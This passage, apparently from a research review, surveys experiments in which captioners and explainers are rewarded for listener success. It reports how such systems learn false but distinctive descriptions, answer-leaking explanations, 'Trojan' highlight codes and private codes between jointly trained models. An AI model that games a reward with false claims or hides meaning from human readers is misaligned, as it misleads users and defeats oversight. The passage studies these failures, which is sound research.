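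Near misses also occur in measured data. For the banana experiment, Degen and colleagues asked other people to rate how typical each object was of each phrase, from 0 to 1. "Brown banana" scored 0.22 for a yellow banana and averaged 0.04 for things that weren't bananas. With those ratings, L0 would pick the yellow banana over an average non-banana 85% of the time on hearing "brown banana". The false phrase would be quite effective, but plain "banana" would reach 95%. Because English has a short, true and distinctive word for bananas, a speaker gains nothing by using a false one.

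The experiments support graded fit as a description of how people choose among words. They are not evidence that people say false things when it helps, because participants had little reason to in these tasks.

### A listener who cares about one question

In *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) kept true-or-false meanings but changed the speaker's goal. They point out that the basic model never favors an utterance that contradicts what the speaker means, yet people say things like "It took a million years to get a table." In their version, a situation has two parts, such as the price of a kettle and how the buyer feels about it, and the speaker may want to convey only one. The model then adds up L0's probability over all situations that match on that part, so errors about the other part don't count.

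Suppose a kettle cost $100 and the buyer wants to convey annoyance at the price. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the price annoys half of the people who pay $100 for a kettle and 99% of those who pay $1,000. L0 then assigns a 50% probability to annoyance after "It cost $100" and a 99% probability after "It cost $1,000". The second utterance also gives L0 a false belief about the price, but the speaker's utility doesn't depend on that belief. The photograph game works the same way when the reward doesn't depend on what the listener believes about the species.

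L1 can usually undo the exaggeration. A $1,000 kettle is very unlikely, so L1 infers that the speaker was expressing a feeling and that the real price was lower. Kao and colleagues told people what price a buyer had named for a kettle, watch or laptop, and asked them to judge what it had really cost. The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.968. They also asked whether the buyer found the item too expensive. People inferred annoyance more strongly from exaggerated prices than from accurate ones, and the model's predictions correlated with these answers at 0.775. The inference requires background knowledge about prices. A version of the model that treated all prices as equally likely didn't reproduce the pattern of exaggeration that people perceived.

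### When a false statement leads to a better decision

Another approach gives false utterances a finite penalty and weighs it against the utterance's effect on the listener's decisions. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) separates these two considerations in a game about gathering mushrooms. Each color and texture has a value, and a mushroom is worth the sum of the values of its color and texture. The speaker knows these values and may make one statement about one feature before the listener chooses from the available mushrooms.

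In the world that Linglib (a library of linguistic theories written as code) gives as the standard case, green is worth 2 and spots are worth 1. "Green is worth 2" is true but useless if no green mushroom is on offer. "Spots are worth 2" is false, but it can steer the listener more firmly to the best mushroom. The speaker's utility combines both considerations:

utility = λ · relevance + (1 − λ) · truthfulness − cost

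Truthfulness is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Relevance measures how much the statement improves the listener's choice. Only truthfulness counts at λ = 0, and only relevance counts at λ = 1.

In the first experiment, people chose freely among 30 statements. Linglib lists the fitted value of λ as 0.55 in the neutral condition, 0.35 in a condition biased towards truth and 0.85 in one biased towards relevance. In the second, people decided whether to endorse particular statements, and the values for the same three conditions were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.90. Sumers and colleagues conclude that people pursue both aims and trade them off by degrees when they conflict. The shift between conditions suggests that the weight people put on truth depends heavily on what they think the task is.

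Linglib goes too far in treating these results as a refutation of Wilson and Sperber's theory on the grounds that relevance alone would mean λ = 1. Relevance in this formula measures only the payoff from a choice, whereas Wilson and Sperber require the conclusions a listener draws to be true.

Earlier simulations by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, had no truth term. They used nine objects made from three shapes and three colors, and a simulated listener chose among three at a time. The simulations compared speakers with three different goals: giving the listener accurate beliefs, getting the listener to pick the best object, and maximizing the listener's expected reward.

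| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener's reward in that choice | Listener's average reward over all choices | True messages if the speaker plans for all nine objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Best object | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 | 44% |
| Highest expected reward | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 | 53% |

Messages that were mostly false more than doubled the reward in the choice they were made for. Across all possible choices, the same messages did slightly worse than a true statement picked at random. An end reader who draws new conclusions from a description is much like a listener facing a choice the message wasn't made for.

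Planning for all nine objects at once made both speakers more truthful. When the simulated speakers also optimized perfectly, the one that maximized expected reward always told the truth, but the one that focused on the best object did so only half the time. More varied tasks help, but they don't guarantee truth under every reward. Linglib describes the limiting case, in which truthfulness is the aim that stays useful across all possible goals.

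In the 2021 simulations of a plain reference game, all three speakers sent only true messages. But no false message in that game pointed to the target, as one does in the thrush scene.

### Can a pragmatic listener repair "a robin"?

If L1 can turn a $1,000 kettle into an annoying $100 one, perhaps L1 can also read "a robin" as "something like a robin". Consider an end reader who knows that the photograph showed either a thrush or a robin and thinks both equally likely. Using the fits above and a gull as the distractor, a speaker with a = 10 says "a robin" for 77% of real robins and 64% of thrushes. What the reader concludes depends on what they assume about the speaker:

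| Reader | Chance that the bird is a robin, after reading "a robin" |
|---|---|
| Takes the words literally, with graded fit | 83% |
| Reasons about the speaker and knows about the gull and the reward | 55% |
| Reasons about the speaker and assumes that the speaker never says anything false | 100% |

The informed reader avoids the mistake only by treating "a robin" as weak evidence. The speaker used the same words for both birds, so no reader can infer from them which bird it was. The reader who trusts the speaker does worse than the literal reader, because pragmatic reasoning from a wrong assumption makes the trusting reader more confident in the error.

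Listeners can correct for hyperbole more easily because its literal meaning is absurd. Someone searching a photo archive has no such clue that "a robin" is false, since robins are common.

Some readers don't reason about the speaker. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect (2021)* studied how people judge evidence from someone who is trying to persuade them, and found that some participants were pragmatic listeners and others were literal ones. Language models may not reason about the speaker reliably either. Zheng and colleagues tested them on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," which can be true but make no sense as sincere statements. They asked each model which sentences it could say in a given situation, and separately which situations a speaker of a given sentence could be in. The models accepted situations in which they would not have said the sentence,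 and letting them reason first made these mismatches more frequent. Such sentences are very different from bird descriptions, but the result is a reason not to rely on a language model to act as L1.

Zheng and colleagues also replace the truth term with a norm that depends on what the speaker is doing. Under this norm, a speaker is allowed to say something false when reading a line aloud from a worksheet, but not when asserting the same line. A reward for listener success doesn't enforce the norm in either case, but the end reader will usually take the description as an assertion.

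### When the meaning function is a neural network

A typical neural listener scores every candidate, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. The exponentiated score serves as f. It is never exactly 0, so no description has a utility of minus infinity. The ratio result also holds exactly, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score multiplies all the fits by the same factor, which cancels out.

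The truth term can't be taken directly from a network trained as a listener. In the thrush scene, 0.2 was a judgment of how well "robin" fits a thrush. Training on correct picks constrains only the differences between a network's scores, so their overall level can drift without affecting the reward. Putting ln f(u, t) from such a listener into the utility therefore wouldn't reliably penalize falsehood. The truth term would need a separate source of judgments about what is true.

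The rational speech act model also covers listeners that rebuild an activation. If the true activation is modeled as the rebuilt vector plus normally distributed error, the listener's log-probability for it is the negative squared distance between the two vectors, apart from constants. The speaker's equation still applies, but the listener term now measures how close the vectors are, which has no built-in connection to whether the English words are true.

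RSA also normally treats the meanings of words as fixed while speaker and listener reason about each other, but joint training changes them. If a listener is rewarded for picking the thrush when the speaker says "a robin", the fit it assigns between "robin" and thrushes will rise. In *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013) model a similar process in people, who work out literal meanings from the way others use words. Degen and colleagues suggest that a word's graded fit might partly reflect how often it has worked in the past. For two models trained only on each other, the fit could reflect past success alone, and "robin" could become a private code for thrushes.

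The thrush scene had only three possible descriptions, but a model that writes free text can choose from an enormous number. Some will be false and extremely distinctive, but others, like "a small brown songbird", will be true and work just as well. The equations don't determine which kind an explainer ends up using, because that depends on which descriptions it tries during training and how much it already favored true sentences when training began.

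## What happened when image descriptions were rewarded for picking out the image?

Listeners got much better at finding the image. It is less clear whether the captions stayed true, because most of these experiments measured listener success but not truth.

### Choosing the best of a hundred captions

Andreas and Klein's system uses a listener to choose among captions and never trains the captioner on the listener's success. It has two neural networks, both trained on about 8,000 cartoon scenes with captions by people. One is an ordinary captioner, which sees a single scene and writes a sentence about it. The other is a listener, which learned to match each caption to its own scene instead of a random one. To describe a target, the system draws 100 sentences from the captioner and outputs the one with the highest score:

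score = (captioner's probability)^λ × (listener's probability of the target)^(1 − λ)

The weight λ sets how much the captioner counts relative to the listener. At λ = 1 the system ignores the distractor and outputs the most probable caption, and at λ = 0 it uses only the listener. To measure the trade-off, Andreas and Klein asked people to rate sentences for fluency from 1 to 5 and to pick the target using the description. People picked the right scene most often when the system used only the listener, but the sentences read badly. A tiny weight on the captioner made the sentences almost perfectly fluent with little loss of accuracy. The final system uses λ = 0.02, where fluency averaged 4.8, the same as for the captioner alone.

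In the final test, people found the target 81% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary captions and 69% for an earlier method that trained a captioner with random distractors. The reported 17% gain could refer to either comparison, because 81% is 17 percentage points above 64% and about 17% higher than 69%. When the two scenes differed by only one object, people found the target 68% of the time, compared with 53% for ordinary captions.

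Andreas and Klein assign Grice's maxim of quality, which requires truthfulness, to the listener network. But a listener's choice depends only on how much better the words fit the target than the distractor, so it can't ensure that a description is true. The human evaluations didn't check truth either. The fluency raters saw sentences without pictures, and the other participants only had to choose a scene. Andreas and Klein do remark that descriptions generally succeeded even when they didn't describe the scene perfectly.

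Andreas and Klein's talk slides include a candidate caption that is plainly false, "Mike is a baseball bat", for a scene in which the cartoon boy Mike is holding one. Pairing the slides' scores with the captions in the most natural way gives the first two columns of numbers here, and the formula gives the rest:

| Caption | Listener | Captioner | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
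|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mike is a baseball bat" | 0.9 | 0.05 | **0.85** | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| "Jenny is standing next to Mike" | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.67 | **0.24** | 0.10 |
| "The sun is in the sky" | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.21 | **0.11** |

The false caption wins easily at λ = 0.02 and keeps winning until λ reaches about 0.35. Above about 0.74, the sentence about the sun wins, although it leaves the listener unsure which image is meant. The listener represents a sentence by its words and short phrases, so the word "bat" probably helps to identify the scene whatever the sentence says about Mike.

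A real captioner's probabilities vary much more than 0.05 and 0.09, but λ = 0.02 shrinks the effect of even huge differences. A caption a thousand times less probable than another loses only 13% of its score, because 1000^(−0.02) is about 0.87. The main protection against false captions is therefore the list of candidates, since a captioner that learned from human captions will seldom propose that Mike is a bat. Drawing more candidates raised human success on the development set from 66% with one to 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000, but a longer list is also more likely to include something strange.

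Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues, in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017), did without a separate listener. Their system runs an ordinary captioner on both images and looks for the sentence s that maximizes

log p(s | target) − (1 − λ) · log p(s | distractor)

The system can apply this rule word by word as it builds the sentence, so it doesn't have to choose from a list of finished captions. Neither part needs examples of people telling two images apart. Vedantam and colleagues tested the system on pairs of similar photographs, with λ = 0.3. Compared with the ordinary captioner, it raised people's success at picking the right photograph from 74.6% to 89.0% on the easier pairs and from 52.5% to 74.1% on the harder ones. The ordinary captioner barely helped on the harder pairs because it often wrote the same caption for both photographs.

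Here too, an unlikely caption can win if it is even less likely for the distractor than for the target. Suppose a true caption has a probability of 2% for both photographs, while a false one has 0.1% for the target and 0.001% for the distractor. At λ = 0.3, the false caption wins with a score of +1.2, against −1.2 for the true one. At λ = 0.9, the true caption wins with −3.5, against −5.8 for the false one. Vedantam and colleagues didn't measure whether captions were true, but one failure they show is a caption that calls a stop sign a policeman.

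The system also explained why a photograph shows one bird species and not another. A version that knew the two species but couldn't see the photograph described a green kingfisher as having red on its chest, though the bird in the photograph had no red there. A version whose captioner saw the photograph mentioned the green crown instead.

### Birds with their species' usual markings

A reward can encourage this kind of mistake if it comes from a listener that can't see the photograph. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a model to complete sentences such as "This is a western grebe because…". The model sees a photograph and a species label. Part of its training is to imitate human captions of the photograph. The rest is a reward,

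R = p(species | sentence)

which is the probability that a text classifier assigns to the correct species after reading only the generated sentence. If most downy woodpeckers described in the training captions have a red spot on the head, mentioning the spot will raise the reward even for a photograph of a woodpecker without one.

Hendricks and colleagues compared models with and without the reward, using 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. For the second column, they compared each generated sentence with the human captions for every species and recorded the correct species' rank. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five models' explanations of 91 photographs.

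| What the model was given | Similarity to human captions of the photograph (CIDEr, higher is better) | Rank of the correct species out of 200 (lower is better) | Bird watchers' average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Photograph, with reward | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Photograph and species | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Photograph and species, with reward | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |
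| Species only | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |

The reward raised the sentences' similarity to human captions of the same photograph by 10 to 12 points. This suggests that it made them more accurate, since adding mainly false markings should have lowered the score. But the score is a poor measure of truth, because a sentence can score fairly well by describing a typical member of the species. The model that was not given the photograph scored 43.8, slightly more than the 42.0 of the model that was given only the photograph.

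When the model was given a photograph of a cliff swallow labeled as a painted bunting, a much more colorful bird, it described a red belly and a blue head. This shows that the species label can override the photograph, but it doesn't separate the label's influence from the reward's.

Two years later, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, checked truth directly by showing people 2,000 photographs with generated explanations and asking whether each phrase matched what was visible. For the 2016 model, 77% of phrases were correct, but only 52% of sentences described the bird correctly throughout. Hendricks and colleagues attribute such errors to markings so common in a species that a model can learn to mention them even when the photograph doesn't show them. They didn't run the same check on a model trained without the reward, so the result doesn't show how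 many of the errors the reward caused.

Their remedy is a "phrase critic" that picks from 100 explanations written by the 2016 model. A separate network finds the part of the photograph that best matches each phrase, such as "red beak", and the critic scores how well the phrases fit. To train the critic, the researchers made false sentences by changing details in true ones, such as turning a red head black. The share of wholly correct sentences rose to 62%, but the share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%. This could be because the critic concentrated the errors in fewer sentences or picked sentences with fewer phrases. The critic also made mistakes, such as approving "red beak" for a black-beaked bird that was holding a red fruit.

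### When the listener learns too

In all these systems, the listener stays fixed while the captions improve. If both models learn together, they can change what words mean. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) showed this with a translation game between two models that could already translate. The first translates French into English, and the second translates that English into German. The first model's reward is the probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence. The reward doesn't directly measure the quality of the English.

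Lee and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. The English became repetitive and ungrammatical, and some words took on new meanings. One trained model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference translation used "child". Its partner could still turn "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into correct German for "a child is sitting on a rock". Nothing in the training data linked "punk" with children, so the two models must have developed this shared meaning during the game.

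Most of the improvement didn't depend on the private code. When Lee and colleagues froze the first model and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.4, and the English didn't change. They got even better results by adding two terms to the reward, one for English that was probable under a language model and one for English that matched a photograph of the scene. With a language model trained on photo captions, the German score reached 27.9 and the English score recovered to 26.2. Training on the original reward had therefore produced a private code even though better English would have scored higher on that reward.

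The language-model term alone made the English fluent but let its meaning drift. Any penalty for unnatural wording has this limit, because calling a thrush "a robin" is wrong but still natural English. The photograph term brought the meaning closer to the original, as one would hope from a check against something outside the two models.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, returned to the cartoon scenes and tested the messages on people. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

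- **Structural drift** makes messages ungrammatical, as in "it is camping camping".
- **Semantic drift** makes messages stop matching the picture. One speaker used "tree" to mean the ground and produced "the tent is in the tree".
- **Pragmatic drift** makes people understand a message differently from the listener that learned alongside the speaker.

The next table shows how often each kind of speaker succeeded on difficult pairs, both with the listener it trained with and with people. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

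| Speaker | Its own listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Learned messages from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Ordinary captioner, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner retrained on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the original captioner | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen captioner, with a reward for choosing among its captions | 92% | 81% |
| The same, but choosing with a learned model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

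Retraining the captioner made its partner better at picking out the image but made people worse at it. Choosing among a frozen captioner's sentences helped both, probably because the reward could not change how the captioner used words. But people's success at picking out the image doesn't measure whether the description is true. Lazaridou and colleagues measured semantic drift only with automatic scores, such as word overlap with human captions.

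In another experiment, the speaker could choose only from captions that people had written for the target, which removed almost all falsehood. When training changed only how the speaker chose a caption, its own listener identified the target 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training could also change both models' vision networks, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess, but the listener picked the right scene. The caption had gained some further meaning for the two models, perhaps the color of the hat or the brightness of the picture. A private code can therefore consist entirely of true sentences, so checking whether captions are true would not detect it.

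Freezing the listener reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. People's success at picking out the image rose for three of the speakers, for example from 69% to 75% for the retrained captioner with the penalty. It fell from 71% to 68% for a speaker that learned captioning and the game together.

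### Understood by one listener and not another

In *Know your audience*, Singh, Ding and colleagues (2022) rewarded a speaker when the first of two listeners found the target image and the second didn't. Both listeners used the same frozen network, but the second saw a changed version of each image, which might be blurred, cropped to one corner or stripped of color. Each target appeared with three random distractors.

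When the second listener saw only shades of gray, the speaker stopped naming objects and named only colors. On pictures of clothes, it first named colors that often weren't in the picture, and both listeners did worse. Under the same reward, it learned the right colors over thousands of further training steps, because wrong ones didn't help the first listener.

This correction depended on having distractors. Singh and colleagues also tried training without them, rewarding the gap between how well the caption matched the target for the first listener and for the second. The speaker then tended to name the same color for every picture, which earned more than an ordinary caption even though the color was usually wrong.

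In some conditions, Singh and colleagues measured whether the speaker named the right objects. When the speaker trained with a single ordinary listener on the colored clothes, it used more color words and named the correct garment more often. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a listener's reward making descriptions more accurate. Because the set of garments was limited and the frozen listener could see them, a false name was unlikely to work better than the true one.

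The results were less clear-cut on everyday photographs. "Person in front of a bicycle" gave way to captions like "red and white", and both listeners ended up far less accurate than at the start. The reward depended on the difference between the listeners, so a drop in both didn't by itself lower it. A speaker trained only on clothes and tested on everyday photographs overused "red", even for some pictures with no red in them. Singh and colleagues didn't test any of the captions on people.

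### Finding one image among many

Other researchers rewarded captions for retrieving an image from a larger set. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) used the other images in each training batch and gave extra weight to the one hardest to tell apart from the target. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler reward. A frozen copy of CLIP, a public model that scores how well a text matches an image, compares the caption with the target and 99 random distractors. The reward is the logarithm of the probability CLIP assigns to the target.

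A captioner trained on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, improved from 74.2% to 84.8% at this task. Human captions reached 76.3%. The effect on similarity to human captions, measured with CIDEr as in the bird study, depended on the captioner's training data. The COCO captioner's score fell slightly on COCO, from 108.6 to 105.4. The score of a captioner trained on web captions fell from 87.2 to 55.3 on web captions but rose from 37.0 to 53.2 on COCO.

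The large fall may be an improvement, because web captions are often poor descriptions. In one example, the original captioner exactly reproduced the web caption "digital art selected for the #". After training with the reward, it wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". People also found the right image more often with the new captions than with the original web captions. Dessì and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean similarity to human captions, so a change in it doesn't show whether the captions became more or less true. None of these scores counts hallucinations, such as mentions of objects that aren't in the picture.

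If the distractors included a robin, the caption "a robin" would fail to pick out a photograph of a thrush, but 99 random photographs will rarely include one. If several of them show small birds, the inaccurate caption "a robin" could still earn a higher reward than "a small bird".

The more recent *Re³Cap* (2026) addresses hallucination directly. It compares the results of searching with an image and with its caption, and treats a mismatch as a sign of hallucination or missing detail. If a photograph of a thrush were captioned "a robin", searching a large collection of bird photographs with the caption would bring up robins, while searching with the photograph would bring up thrushes. The comparison could therefore reveal a mistake that the game with the gull rewards. It would be less useful in a collection with few robins or thrushes.

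*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) notes that asking a captioning model for more detail can itself increase hallucination. It proposes training the model to preserve fine visual differences by matching its internal representation to that of a frozen image model.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) rewards captions by comparing their individual claims instead of asking a listener to choose an image. In its experiments, rewards that gave the whole caption one score reduced hallucinations partly because the captions left more out. One reward based on separate claims kept omissions low, and another steadily reduced false claims without a large increase in omissions.

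## What happens when the listener must guess a model's output or a neuron's activity?

An explainer can now succeed by hinting at the answer without giving the reason for it. A caption that singles out one photograph among a hundred equally likely ones has to convey about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100). A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has only two possible outputs, so an explanation needs to convey at most one bit for the listener to identify its decision. The rest of the explanation can be true, false or irrelevant without changing the reward.

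Suppose a review reads "The plot is tedious and the ending is slow", and a classifier labels it negative because of the word "tedious" alone. Each of these explanations would lead a listener to guess "negative":

| Explanation | What is wrong with it | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "The review calls the acting wooden." | False statement: the review doesn't mention the acting | Read the review |
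| "The classifier thought the review was negative." | Leaked answer: true, but gives no reason | See whether the explanation adds anything to the answer |
| "The review calls the ending slow." | Unrepresentative emphasis: true of the review, but the classifier ignored it | Change the review and see whether the label changes |

Around 2020, researchers in this area worried mostly about leaked answers.

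### Explanations made of copied words

In the game that Treviso and Martins designed, the explainer could only copy words out of the review, so it couldn't make a false statement about it. The layperson saw the copied words without their order. The machine version of the layperson was simple because a more powerful one might guess well even from bad explanations.

Most of the explainers were existing methods for ranking words. One ranks words by attention, the weights a classifier uses to combine them. Another uses gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word's representation would change the output. Given ten words per film review, the layperson matched the classifier 93% of the time with attention and 86% with gradients. So the words with the largest local effect on the classifier were not always the most useful to a listener.

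Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together, to minimize

loss = −log p(ŷ | m) + ‖h̃ − h‖²

Here ŷ is the classifier's label, m is the set of copied words, and p(ŷ | m) is the probability the layperson gives that label after seeing those words. The classifier's internal representation of the review is h, and h̃ is the explainer's prediction of h. The first term rewards the layperson's success in identifying the label. The second should make the explainer consider how the classifier reached its decision, but it depends on the explainer's internal states, not the words it sends, so it affects word choice only indirectly.

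To prevent a private code, such as "the" for positive and "of" for negative, Treviso and Martins banned 127 very common words. They also limited how often the explainer saw the classifier's label, to only 20% of cases by the end of training. When they varied this share on film reviews, the layperson matched the classifier 93.0% of the time if the explainer never saw the label and 99.9% if it always did. But as the match improved, the explainer relied more on a small stock of words. The variety of the words it copied, measured as entropy, fell from 6.2 to 3.7, while every other explainer scored above 9.

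Treviso and Martins then asked people to guess the labels from the words. On film reviews, people matched the classifier 97% of the time with the jointly trained explainer, compared with 89% for the next best. The other task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The listener saw all of the second sentence and a few words of the first. With the jointly trained explainer, the machine layperson matched the classifier 93.5% of the time, but people did so only 58% of the time, their worst result with any explainer. The explainer and the machine layperson had presumably developed a private code, even though every word came from the text.

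### Answers hidden in the highlighting

A related type of system has a selector, which highlights some words of a text, and a predictor, which receives only those words and outputs a label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, pointed out that the selector processes the whole text, so it could compute the label itself and then highlight words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative". The predictor would need only the positions of the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. Researchers had previously considered highlights from these systems faithful because the predictor had no other input.

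In one test, a second classifier was trained to predict a system's decision from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system, where chance was 50%. On news stories with four possible topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time for three systems, where chance was 25%. In another test, the classifier used only counts, such as the number of highlighted words, commas and capital letters. For one system, these counts predicted the decision on film reviews 58% of the time, compared with 51% for the same counts taken from the full review.

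Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the predictors used these signals. The number of highlights could also differ by label without being a code, for example if negative reviews give more reasons. But nothing in the training discouraged such a code.

The selector can also highlight words that misrepresent why it classified a review as it did. It might classify a review as negative because of "I want my money back" but highlight only "slow". If it highlights "slow" only in reviews it has already classified as negative, the predictor will learn that "slow" means negative. The highlighted word then determines the predictor's answer, but it isn't why the system as a whole classified the review as negative.

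Joint training can get stuck on a poor explanation even when a better one would score better, as happened with the distorted English in Lee and colleagues' translation game. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two sentences, where the first is the better guide to the label. The loss is 1 if the selector and predictor both use the first sentence, and 2 if both use the second. But if both are using the second and only the selector switches to the first, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor hasn't learned to use that sentence. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. Neither model can reduce the loss by changing on its own, so both stay with the worse sentence.

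### Measuring what an explanation adds to the answer

Explanations in free text can state the answer outright. Hase and colleagues estimated that people's explanations gave it away about 85% of the time for a set of common-sense questions and about 97% for the sentence-pair task. They didn't treat this as a fault in itself. A listener who reads only "The review calls the ending slow" can also guess the label, and most good reasons point to the answer in this way. What they wanted to know was whether an explanation helps beyond that. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability, has four steps:

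1. A listener guesses the model's answer from the question alone, and then from the question and the explanation together.
2. The listener also guesses from the explanation alone. If this guess is right, the explanation counts as leaking.
3. For leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, subtract the listener's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it.
4. Average the two differences, giving both groups equal weight.

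Here is an example with 100 made-up explanations:

| Group | Explanations | Right from the question alone | Right with the explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 (75%) | 80 (100%) | +25 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |

The listener is right 90 times with the explanations and 72 times without them, so overall they seem to help a lot. But the adjusted score is only (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5 points, because the explanations that don't give away the answer mislead the listener.

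The experiments compared people's explanations with those from several language models, and another language model acted as the listener. Some models saw the answer before writing an explanation to support it, while others saw only the question.

| Source of the explanations | Common-sense questions: listener accuracy | Adjusted score | Sentence pairs: listener accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
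| People | 90% | 14.7 | 98% | 4.3 |
| Model that explains every possible answer, then chooses one | 89% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |
| Model that explains the answer it has given | 92% | −1.3 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| Model that explains without seeing its answer | 81% | −7.1 | 94% | −15.8 |

On the common-sense questions, the listener was most accurate with the model that explained its own answers, but that model's adjusted score was indistinguishable from zero. Training such a model on listener accuracy would therefore be a poor way to get informative reasons.

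Hase and colleagues also tried a reward that penalizes leaking:

reward = α · p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ | e)

The explainer is rewarded more when the listener can identify the model's answer from the question and explanation together, and less when the explanation alone reveals it. With one optimization method, the share of explanations that leaked the answer in this way fell from 86% to 75% for one model on the common-sense questions. But only one of the four changes in adjusted score was statistically significant, an improvement from −15.8 to −10.1. A version using reinforcement learning was unstable.

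Human ratings might not solve the problem. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations didn't correlate well with the adjusted score, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. The adjusted score doesn't measure truth either, so a false reason still raises the score if it helps the listener.

### A reward that also checks the claims

A 2025 method does include truth in the reward. It applies the rational speech act model to image classifiers, and comes from the same work as the earlier example of wording a diagnosis differently for doctors and patients. An explanation is a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, each marked yes or no, such as "yellow belly (yes)" or "brown upperparts (no)". The listener has to guess the classifier's label from the list without seeing the image.

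The explainer can still make false statements with this vocabulary. It chooses both the feature and the yes or no, so it can write "yellow belly (yes)" for a bird without one. The reward discourages this by including fidelity, which is how well the claims agree with annotations of the image, alongside utility, which is the listener's success. A weight α sets how much utility counts. The "literal" explainer has α = 0 and is rewarded only for fidelity, while the "pragmatic" explainer in the main experiments uses α = 0.2. A typical bird photograph shows only about 30 of the 312 listed features, so a correct "no" earns less than a correct "yes" to keep the explainer from scoring easily with denials.

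In each round of training, the explainer writes four candidate explanations of an image, and the reward determines which is better in each of the six possible pairs. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on such comparisons, then makes the better explanation in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Finally, the listener trains on new explanations from the updated explainer.

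| Images | Possible labels | Claims per explanation | Listener success, literal explainer | Listener success, pragmatic explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13% | 53% |
| Everyday photographs | 300 | 12 | 34% | 67% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 85% | 99% |

The researchers also measured truth as the share of claims whose yes or no was correct. For birds, the two explainers were about equally accurate at every length tested, so listener success rose about fourfold with little loss of accuracy. For X-rays, the literal explainer was more accurate, which the researchers read as a possible trade-off between truth and usefulness. The X-rays have only two possible labels, so most of the content of an X-ray explanation doesn't affect the listener's success.

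Explanations of different birds with the same label were more alike than the annotations of those birds, and the claims marked "no" hardly varied. The researchers suggest that the explainer and listener may cooperate by settling on a constant explanation for each label. This explanation describes a typical member of the species and works almost like a code for the answer. The literal explainer's claims were also unusually similar, so the reward for listener success can't be the only cause of the similarity.

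Forty people then tried to identify five bird species from the claims alone. For the American goldfinch, a yellow bird with black wings, 6% were right with the literal explainer, which listed true features like "black eye" and "solid belly" but never mentioned yellow. The figure was 52% with the pragmatic explainer and 79% with a version that could mention only the head, colors and patterns. The machine listener had identified goldfinches every time from the unrestricted pragmatic explanations, so its accuracy overstated how useful they were to people.

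The reward doesn't stop an explanation from emphasizing details that help the listener but that the classifier didn't use, such as a black wing. The researchers accept this limit and suggest checking the claims only against concepts that have a statistically significant effect on the classifier's predictions.

### Choosing a label for a neuron

Researchers also write short labels for parts of a network, such as a neuron that responds to certain images. MILAN, a method that Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the image regions E that activate a neuron most strongly. It then chooses the description d with the highest value of

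log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

The first term is higher when the description is probable given those regions, and the second favors descriptions that are rare in general. The weight λ sets how much rarity counts. Suppose a neuron responds to the heads of brown songbirds, and none of the regions shows a robin. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Label | Probability given the regions | Probability in general | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
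|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "birds" | 0.30 | 0.02 | **−1.20** | 1.14 | 2.71 |
| "heads of brown songbirds" | 0.05 | 0.0005 | −3.00 | **1.56** | 4.61 |
| "heads of robins" | 0.01 | 0.00005 | −4.61 | 1.34 | **5.30** |

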